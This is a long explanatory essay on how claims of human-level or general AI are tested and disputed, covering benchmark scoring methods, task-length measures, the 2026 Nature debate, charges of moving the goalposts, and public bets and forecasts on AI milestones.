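M(p) = [ (1/n) · Σ s^p ]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The case where p is 0 needs a separate definition and gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean. For two abilities with scores of 90 and 10, these three means are 50, 30 and 18.

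Fourati puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58 per cent, one percentage point above the total in the table, and its geometric mean at 16 per cent. His preferred measure averages the results for every p between −1 and 1, which gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

The 16 per cent depends heavily on how Fourati handles a zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times larger would still be tiny, but it would double the result. The geometric mean also rises too sharply when a score improves slightly from zero. If GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10 for storing memories, its total would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean, calculated without the substitute, would rise from 0 to 54.

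Which method is better depends on whether a weak ability limits the others. Fourati argues that it does, because the weakest part of a machine can limit the whole. However, Musser notes that some people with brain damage lose the ability to understand or speak words but can still do maths, play chess and compose music. Fourati's method would give them a very low score, though few would deny that they have general intelligence. Reporting the ten scores separately avoids this problem but does not give a single answer.

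### Questions for specialists

The questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* are far beyond the typical person. Phan and colleagues (2025) collected them from specialists in more than a hundred subjects, and one asks for a translation of an inscription in Palmyrene, a script from the Roman period. The team rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, so low initial scores were partly a result of the design.

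In early 2025 the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The early 2025 models answered without tools, so the two figures don't show how much of the gain came from better models and how much from looking things up or running calculations.

No one person could answer most of these questions, so the natural human comparison is a team with one specialist for each subject, like the last column of the invented example. A model that scores 74.2 per cent very probably knows more of the answers than any individual does. That doesn't mean it can do each specialist's job as well as the specialist can, because short questions with one checkable answer don't test whether it can choose a problem worth studying or notice that an experiment has gone wrong.

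### Right half the time, or four times in five

A machine that scores 80 per cent may always succeed at the same 80 per cent of the tasks, or it may have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each one. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first machine, but the second may fail at any task.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a measure that makes the required reliability explicit. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, at a task that takes a person time t. The curve has the form

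p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer.

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese press, reports a task length for GPT-6 of 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability, but only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. If both figures lie on a curve like METR's, b is about 0.6. The same curve would give about 18 minutes at 90 per cent reliability and 5 minutes at 95 per cent, although predictions that far along a fitted curve are rough.

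Which success rate matters depends on how easily someone can check the work. When a computer can verify each attempt, as Lean does with proofs, a 50 per cent chance of success is enough, because at least one of four independent attempts will succeed about 94 per cent of the time. Even 80 per cent is too low if a mistake would go unnoticed until it had done harm.

Neither figure shows whether GPT-6 is at human level, because skilled people fail at long tasks too. METR bases its times on people who succeeded, much as the ARC-AGI-3 baseline leaves out players who didn't finish a level. A fair comparison would also need to measure how often skilled people succeed at a 12-hour task.

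### Coffee, a degree and a job

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When one asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced the part of the agreement that depended on AGI. A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

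AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which represents researchers who work on AGI, therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Three of these are about ordinary life:

- The coffee test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.
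- The robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as the human students and earn a degree.
- The employment test, which the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, requires machines to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

Each of the three tests sets a different human standard. Almost any adult can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, a minority earn degrees, and no single person could do every job.

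The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain. It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence, which is a reason to withhold judgment on those dimensions rather than count them as failures.

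The available results were uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests everyday computer use. The AGI Society also lists 57.2 per cent on *Humanity's Last Exam* with tools and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

The society also raised the question of how many machines may share the credit. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. Someone who credits Astra with the proof is comparing people with a company's whole range of models rather than with one model.

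The coffee test would also need a robot, and Astra has no body. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* explains that AGI at first included physical tasks such as making coffee or fixing a car, and that most of the field adopted narrower definitions when robotics fell behind. This change made the standard easier to meet, but people who accuse sceptics of making it harder rarely mention it.

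Employment tests are harder to dismiss as tests of physical ability, because many jobs need only a computer. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. In its first four months, the shop fell behind on rent and lost $62,000, and the AI approved staff leave without thinking it through. Plenty of human shopkeepers also lose money in their first months, so this result needs to be compared with those of people who opened similar shops.

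## When changing the test is fair and when it is an evasion

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist (not the Bergen who ran Turing tests with Jones). They turned the goalposts charge into a point about scientific method, arguing that a hypothesis has become a dogma if its defenders revise it to escape each new AI success.

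### The case in Nature

Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. People reason this way about each other. They talk to a new colleague, watch her solve problems and conclude that she is intelligent because that best explains what she does. They don't need to look inside her head. The evidence accumulates over time, since no single conversation is enough to settle the question.

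Chen and colleagues ask readers to judge machines the way they judge people. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on their article in the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes their remark that we credit people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than language models now provide.

Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is what a Turing test might show, such as basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that the models of early 2026 had reached the lower two tiers and that demanding the highest would be unfair because so few people reach it. They also said that general intelligence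 doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike design.

They had short replies to the usual objections:

| Objection to language models | Reply |
|---|---|
| They have no model of the world | A world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different |
| They have no body | People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's disability took nothing from his intelligence |
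| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when someone asks it a question could still be intelligent |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |
| They state falsehoods with confidence | People have false memories and biases too |

The reply about chess masters is right about chess, but a player who reached master strength in one year is a better bet to learn Go than one who took ten. By Chollet's definition, that difference in learning speed is a difference in intelligence. The reply about falsehoods leaves out whether mistakes are predictable. One reader of Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge runs out and would probably make her mistakes beyond that point, but thought that a model's mistakes are completely unpredictable.

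Daniel Story, another reader, noticed a shift in the definition. Chen and colleagues began with a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics brought up tasks that involve movement, the group called this demand biased towards humans. But their own definition used humans as the standard, and Story counts control of movement among human cognitive abilities. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task, and Hawking's case would support them, but they would have to argue for that definition of "cognitive".

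The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the inference itself. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that fruit grew on a plant. But if she learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf, she ought to look harder. Maudlin thinks that knowing how engineers built a language model should make us more cautious in the same way. This agrees with the earlier likelihood-ratio example, in which a win at chess became weaker evidence once programmers had a specialised way to achieve it.

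When someone then asked Maudlin whether performance alone could ever convince him that a system very unlike a human was intelligent, he said no, because a large enough look-up table could produce the same output. He knew that such a table might not fit in the universe, but thought that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller. This argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

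In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argued that we need not credit a language model with intelligence, because its known mechanism, predicting text statistically, already explains what it does. We have no such alternative explanation for human behaviour. Vannacci would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

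No machine that people build and understand could meet this condition. People would fail it too if neuroscientists fully worked out how the brain produces behaviour. McDermott's answer to the complaint about blind search also applies here, since any full explanation of intelligence has to be in terms of parts that aren't intelligent. Turing had already observed in his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, that we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* connects this remark with his choice of average people as judges, since experts would be more likely to explain a machine's intelligence away.

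### Who changed the standard

In their reply in Nature and a longer version online, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that AGI had always meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. On their account, the people who moved the goalposts are those who now accept high benchmark scores or economically useful work instead.

They gave two examples of good performance that reveals less than it seems to. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. This doesn't mean that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models' final ratings often agreed with people's, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave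 confident answers.

The early definition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on most is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also gave a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is how well the agent does in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes ten more bits to describe than another has about a thousandth of the weight. The formula resembles an ordinary benchmark average, but it includes an unlimited number of tasks and has a fixed rule for weighting them.

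This supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues on breadth, because practising a short list of tasks would raise an agent's score only a little. But V records only results, so the definition is as behavioural as the Turing test, and they criticise behavioural definitions in the same article. The formula could rank two machines if anyone could calculate it, but it sets no threshold for AGI. Legg now uses typical human performance as his minimum.

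They also cite the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, as a recent defence of the original standard. That definition requires a wide range of abilities but measures them with sets of test questions. The record therefore supports their claim that breadth was part of the standard from early on, but it gives much less support to the idea that the standard also concerned how a machine works inside.

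People have lowered the standard in narrower fields too. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) gives the example of machine translation. Early researchers measured how far a system fell short of perfect accuracy, partly because they had intelligence work in mind, where a mistranslation could cause a political crisis. By 2017 people valued translation software for a significantly different task that didn't demand the same accuracy. Its success at that task didn't show that machines had met the original standard.

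### Claims that later results have overtaken

When the exchange began in February, the demand for competence in unfamiliar environments was a strong objection to Chen and colleagues. A month later, the best models scored close to zero on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions. By September, a model had a nearly perfect score and usually needed fewer moves than people. Anyone who made unfamiliar environments the test in February has to count this result as strong evidence in the machines' favour, even though the games are small.

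Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that language models struggle with long chains of reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, which several proof-checking programs have confirmed. The proof also counters their remark that some of the problems AI had solved were merely obscure. They attributed Turing test passes to the gullibility of inexpert judges. That explanation fits Eugene Goostman but not GPT-4.5, which interrogators chose over a real person.

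Other parts of their case have held up better. Models still depend on people to choose many of their tasks and check the results, and still sometimes get easy questions wrong, especially questions about pictures.

Their economic evidence was weaker to begin with. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. That is a forecast, and most of the decade is still to come. Firms may also be slow to adopt a capable machine for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

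### What reading about AI does to people's standards

People who accuse others of moving the goalposts often blame wounded pride. When AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people who discussed its wins often seemed defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*). Psychologists had long known that people define their own group by contrast with other groups, and Santoro and Monin wondered whether AI had become one of those groups.

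The researchers listed 20 human attributes. They thought people share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. They considered the other ten distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

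In the main experiment, half of about 800 participants read an article about the AI revolution, and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. All of them then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. The result held in further experiments, including one in which the researchers simply told participants that AI was improving. In a summary published by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the researchers put the total at nearly 5,000 participants in four experiments. All of them took part before ChatGPT made language models widely known.

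Santoro and Monin expected people who read about AI to rate logic and language as less essential to being human. Instead, participants gave more weight to what machines lacked and no less weight to what machines could do. Santoro and Monin called this result the AI effect, but it differs from the effect McCorduck described, which was closer to what they had expected.

The question was also about being human rather than being intelligent. Someone could decide that love matters more to being human than she used to think, and still consider a chess program intelligent. The experiments therefore support only part of the story about wounded pride. News about AI changes what people emphasise about themselves, but no participant had set a standard for machine intelligence and then withdrawn it.

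Everyday remarks are just as hard to interpret. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) considers what people mean when they say "That's not really AI, that's just…" about a familiar program. They may have changed their minds about whether the task requires intelligence, as the AI effect implies. Or they may always have reserved the word "AI" for machines with general intelligence, in which case their standard hasn't changed.

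Even proof of wounded pride would not show that a critic was wrong. A student who fails an exam has an obvious motive for calling it unfair, but the exam may still contain a question with no correct answer, and someone has to read the question to find out. Companies that sell AI have a motive to announce that AGI has arrived, and that doesn't prove them wrong either. A motive is a good reason to check an argument carefully, especially if the argument depends on facts that only the speaker can see.

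### Neptune and the epicycles

*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay on Substack, suggests judging a change of standard by what the change achieves. It uses the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes. The essay is probably by the philosopher Joshua August Skorburg, who goes by Gus and writes about AI on Substack, according to the University of Guelph's *Joshua August (Gus) Skorburg*.

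Scientists rarely abandon a successful theory as soon as an observation contradicts it. They usually change some other assumption first, and Lakatos wanted to know when this is reasonable. When astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the path Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. They calculated where it must be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. The new assumption explained the old problem and also predicted something nobody had seen. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if it makes changes of this kind.

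Astronomers who followed Ptolemy believed that the planets circled the Earth. When a planet's observed path didn't fit, they added a smaller circle, or epicycle, to its motion. The epicycles could explain positions astronomers had already recorded, but according to the essay they predicted nothing new. A research programme that only adjusts its theory to fit contrary observations in this way is degenerating.

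A fair change can still turn out to be wrong. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated where Neptune would be, later proposed another unseen planet to explain a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit. This was fair because he told astronomers what to look for. They never found the planet, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the irregularity without it.

Critics of AI do the equivalent of adding epicycles when they start from the conclusion that machines aren't intelligent and add a requirement whenever a machine meets the last one. The complaint that language models "only interpolate", or fill in between examples they have seen, can be used this way. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers, pointed out that in data as complex as language, almost any new input counts as going beyond the examples.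 Unless critics say beforehand what would count as more than interpolation, no result can prove them wrong.

Two participants in the same discussion disagreed in a better way. One reported that the models of the time could draw a possum but put the labels for its body parts in the wrong places, and blamed the models' lack of experience of the physical world. The other blamed the way developers had attached vision to language models, and expected the models to pass this test within one to three years. If models without bodies learn to label possums, the first explanation will look much weaker.

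*Summits and Goalposts* treats the ARC-AGI series as progressive because Chollet has a positive theory of intelligence and each version tests a specific ability before machines have it. For instance, the second version tests whether machines can combine rules, and the third tests whether they can explore and set goals. The essay therefore defends a fourth version in advance against the charge of moving the goalposts.

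The comparison with Neptune is only partly convincing. A new test that machines fail shows that its designers have found something machines can't yet do, but they could have found it by trial and error, without a theory of intelligence. A prediction about something outside the test would be more like the prediction of Neptune. Chollet made one in 2019, when he suggested that a program able to solve his puzzles could also learn many other tasks.

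The essay also defends some standards that people discover only after a machine comes close to meeting them. It calls the old standard a false summit, a lower peak that hides the real one until climbers reach it. One student in a graduate seminar on friendship with chatbots had human friends they knew only through text. The student realised they had always expected to meet these friends if one of them travelled nearby, which a chatbot can't do. They had never put this expectation into words, but they would have been hurt if a human friend had ignored it, so it was a real part of the friendship and not an excuse for excluding machines.

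### Whether a test measures what its name promises

People usually replace a test because it measures the wrong thing. Psychologists say such a test has low construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the intended ability well. For example, a mathematics exam written in difficult English partly measures how well students read English.

The horse Clever Hans, famous in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers themselves, and Hans nearly always failed. He had been relying on his questioners' small, unintended movements to know when to stop tapping. Pfungst made the test harder after Hans had passed the easier one, but he wasn't moving the goalposts, because a horse that could do arithmetic would have passed both.

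*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by Melanie Mitchell, recommends borrowing methods from researchers who study animals and young children. These researchers can't ask their subjects how they reached an answer, so they vary the task to rule out other explanations. Elazar's experiments with Winograd schemas did much the same for language models by giving credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right.

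Hernández-Orallo distinguishes testing a task from testing an ability. A company that wants a chess program can test it by having it play chess, which measures what the company cares about. Construct validity becomes a problem when the company treats the same games as a test of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo therefore recommends testing specialised systems on tasks and general systems on abilities.

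A test of an ability can miss part of it even when nobody cheats. A law professor in the Leiter Reports discussion said that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because the models learn from written judgments and judges don't write down all their reasons. A test that compared models' arguments with published judgments would miss this difference.

The name "human-level intelligence" may also wrongly suggest that there is a single thing to measure. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to Chen and colleagues, describes it as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to their question is yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether minds can be ranked on a single scale, and Goldfeder (2026) argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. If they are right, some changes of test switch to a different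 ability without raising or lowering the standard, and researchers should say when they do this.

### Four checks on a change of standard

Four questions help to tell a fair correction from an evasion.

- **Did anyone state the flaw before a machine passed?** Almost any test looks flawed to someone who searches for flaws after an unwelcome result. But a flaw that someone finds late may still be real, as with the Winograd schemas.
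- **Does the new standard rest on a positive account?** Its supporters should be able to say what intelligence is and why the new test bears on it.
- **Would people pass it?** If most people would fail, it may be a good test of something, but it isn't a test of ordinary human intelligence.
- **Does it risk a new prediction?** Its supporters should name a result that would count against them.

The answers depend on who is changing the standard and why, so the same change can be fair from one person and evasive from another:

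| Change of standard | Flaw stated first? | Positive account? | Would people pass? | New prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess to Go, Wilkins in 1991 | Yes | Partly | Very few could beat a champion | Yes |
| Chess to Go, newspapers from 1997 | No | Hardly any | Very few could beat a champion | Only about dates |
| Turing test to puzzles, Chollet in 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-1 to later versions | Yes | Yes | Many would | Yes |
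| Vannacci's condition | Not for any one test | No | Perhaps not for ever | No |
| AGI as a level of profit | No | No | No | Only about business |

Wilkins's switch from chess to Go was fair because he stated his objection to chess six years before Deep Blue's win and committed himself to a list of what a Go program would need. Part of the list turned out to be wrong, which shows that his claims could be tested. But beating a champion at either game takes more than ordinary human ability, so someone who wanted to know whether a machine was as intelligent as a typical person had no reason to wait for Kasparov or Lee Sedol to lose.

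Chollet called the Turing test a red herring six years before GPT-4.5 passed it. He objected that it leaves the definition of intelligence to unreliable judges who have no clear definition themselves, and he offered his own definition and test in its place. Someone who first dismissed the Turing test in 2025 and suggested nothing better would be much closer to evasion. Segersven and Henttonen risked being wrong by predicting that a model would fail the Turing test in Finnish, and they reported that it had passed.

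The ARC Prize Foundation began work on the second version of its test about two years before o3's high score on the first, so it wasn't reacting to that result. It also predicted how much exploration an AI would need in the games of ARC-AGI-3, and reported that the best models' results had proved the prediction wrong.

It is harder to say whether people would pass the tests in the series, since testers failed about half the time on the second and third versions. The foundation's ideas for future tests, such as open-ended innovation and an AI's ability to improve itself, would be even harder for people, because few people make major innovations and hardly any could build a better AI. Such tests could be very useful, but a machine that failed them might still match almost everyone. Chen and colleagues could fairly complain if sceptics used these tests to deny that the machine had reached the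 human level.

The same checks apply to people who lower the bar, but the timing check is then whether they criticized the old standard before machines had trouble meeting it. Most of the field dropped physical tasks from its definitions of AGI when robotics fell behind, which looks suspicious. But Hawking's example is a good reason to separate intelligence from movement, and it would be just as good if robots did physical tasks well. Anyone who drops physical tasks for this reason should say that the new definition covers only mental work.

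Profit is harder to defend as a standard. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profits. Such a definition can be convenient in a contract because accountants can check it, but it has almost no construct validity as a measure of intelligence. A narrow program that chooses which advertisements to show could earn that much if enough people used it, and a machine that matched people at everything might earn nothing if a competitor gave a similar one away.

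No person could meet the economic standard, so it isn't simply a lower bar. The two sides in Nature reject economic standards for opposite reasons. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that defining AGI by useful work weakened the original idea. Chen and colleagues, as Johnson reports, object that industry leaders ask for things like perfect reliability, which nobody demands of an intelligent person. Chen's group also treats profit as a possible result of intelligence rather than part of it.

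## Milestones fixed in advance: bets, forecasting questions and warning signs

In 1968, David Levy bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years. The bet left little to argue about because it named the opponent, the game and the deadline. Most people who propose milestone tests never write down terms like these, so critics can rarely show that anyone changed the terms later.

A forecast is more useful if it includes a probability. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about the risks of AI, each estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Both thought it unlikely, but Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky above 16 per cent. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions for play money, tracked the disagreement.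 In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, which met the gold-medal standard. That result was at least twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted them equally should have moved to odds of at least 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour.

Forecasters can also postpone the date without changing the standard. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, treats the second prediction as the first with a later date, and says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no reply.

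### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he is about 91 per cent sure of winning. Both have promised to donate their share even if they win, so the prize is choosing the charity. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

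The two men agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. Developers may adapt a system to a task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. A panel acceptable to both sides will judge the outcome and have broad discretion.

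No ruling has come yet, so the last column below gives only the evidence available in December 2026.

| Task | Human standard | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Ordinary adult | Unsettled; vision is still a weak point |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Probably close |
| Write engaging obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adult | Unsettled; models write fluently but still make things up |
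| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Strong partial evidence from ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Unsettled, for the same reason as obituaries |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Models write programs this long; "bug-free" is hard to show |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Exceptional | No accepted example |
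| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Exceptional | No accepted example |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | Exceptional | The nearest candidates are in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Exceptional | Probably close |

Marcus's own count is lower than the table might suggest. The day before GPT-6 Astra's release, he put the number of tasks solved at approximately zero. On release day, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that no AI had succeeded at any of them as far as he knew. An unsigned news item, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived*, credits him with a later count of one or two, which may reflect what he learned about Astra or may be a mistake.

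Only six of the tasks are at the ordinary or expert level, so AI must complete at least two of the four exceptional ones to reach eight. If it manages the proofs, it still needs to produce a prize-worthy book or screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. Few people could do any of these, so Marcus could win the bet even if AI had surpassed most people at everything on the list that most people can do.

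Marcus agreed to the bet on these ten requirements in December 2024, ten months before the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues appeared. That order of events doesn't support Forrester's charge that Marcus helped write the definition and then shifted the debate to the requirements, because he was returning to an older standard. It is still fair to ask why he uses two standards, since a machine could meet the definition without making him lose the bet.

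Marcus and Brundage have openly changed the terms since the bet began. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the last task, they limited it to proofs that build on mathematics already in computer-checkable libraries. An AI must now convert 20 papers from different areas and get all 20 right. The two also raised the standard for obituaries to the length and quality of those in The New York Times, so it is odd to describe writing them as something expected of an ordinary adult.

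The task about discoveries is the most likely to cause an argument. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so judges would have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so they would also have to decide how much help counts as "little". OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 came from an internal model, and Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that the company had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure or failure rate. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might not generalise beyond subjects where a computer can check the answer.

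### A question that outlived its wording

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts into one estimate. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has attracted about 1,700 forecasters, and people often quote its estimate as a date for AGI. What they are quoting is a date for a single system that meets four conditions. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the early wording:

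- It can reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- It scores at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande.
- It scores as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
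- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game, so four separate programs joined together would not qualify. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

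By February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, considered three of the four conditions met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

His count follows the spirit of the question better than its wording. GPT-4, a later and stronger model than GPT-3, scored only 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande. A model trained on much of the web has very probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so on a strict reading it could get every question right and still not qualify. He also named three different models, though newer ones could presumably do everything those three did. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so the Turing condition refers to a prize that no longer exists. Metaculus' separate question *When will the Loebner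 Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

The Atari condition is hard because of the time limit. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human baseline on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it needed far more than 100 hours of practice. Since language models became the centre of the field, companies have had little reason to spend money on a game from 1984.

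This may explain why the forecast date moved back during 2025. In a copy of the question from February 2025, the median date was 2026. By June it was 7 February 2027, and by late October it was 17 October 2027. AI won its Olympiad gold between June and October, yet the date slipped by more than eight months in that time. Forecasters could have become more impressed with AI and still moved the date back, because they were predicting when somebody would meet a particular list of requirements.

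Metaculus has a harder version of the question, for "general" rather than "weakly general" AI. In October 2025 its median forecast was June 2033, nearly six years later than for the weaker version, and the gap comes entirely from the definitions. Even the harder version may not capture what people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question will be one the market's author isn't comfortable calling AGI. Its few traders put the chance at 76 per cent.

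### What the experts expected

Surveys allow a broader check because they ask many researchers about many tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 survey answered by 352 machine-learning researchers. Among other things, the researchers estimated when there would be an even chance that AI could do each of 32 tasks.

| Task | Median forecast | What happened |
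|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals in six-player games, though not in the tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Apparently not yet |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but it did not work from video |
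| Write simple programs in the language Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could by 2021 |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could by 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after a human number of games | 2034 | No known example |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam; the best student had scored 90 |
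| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, without help | 2059 | Probably close in 2026 |

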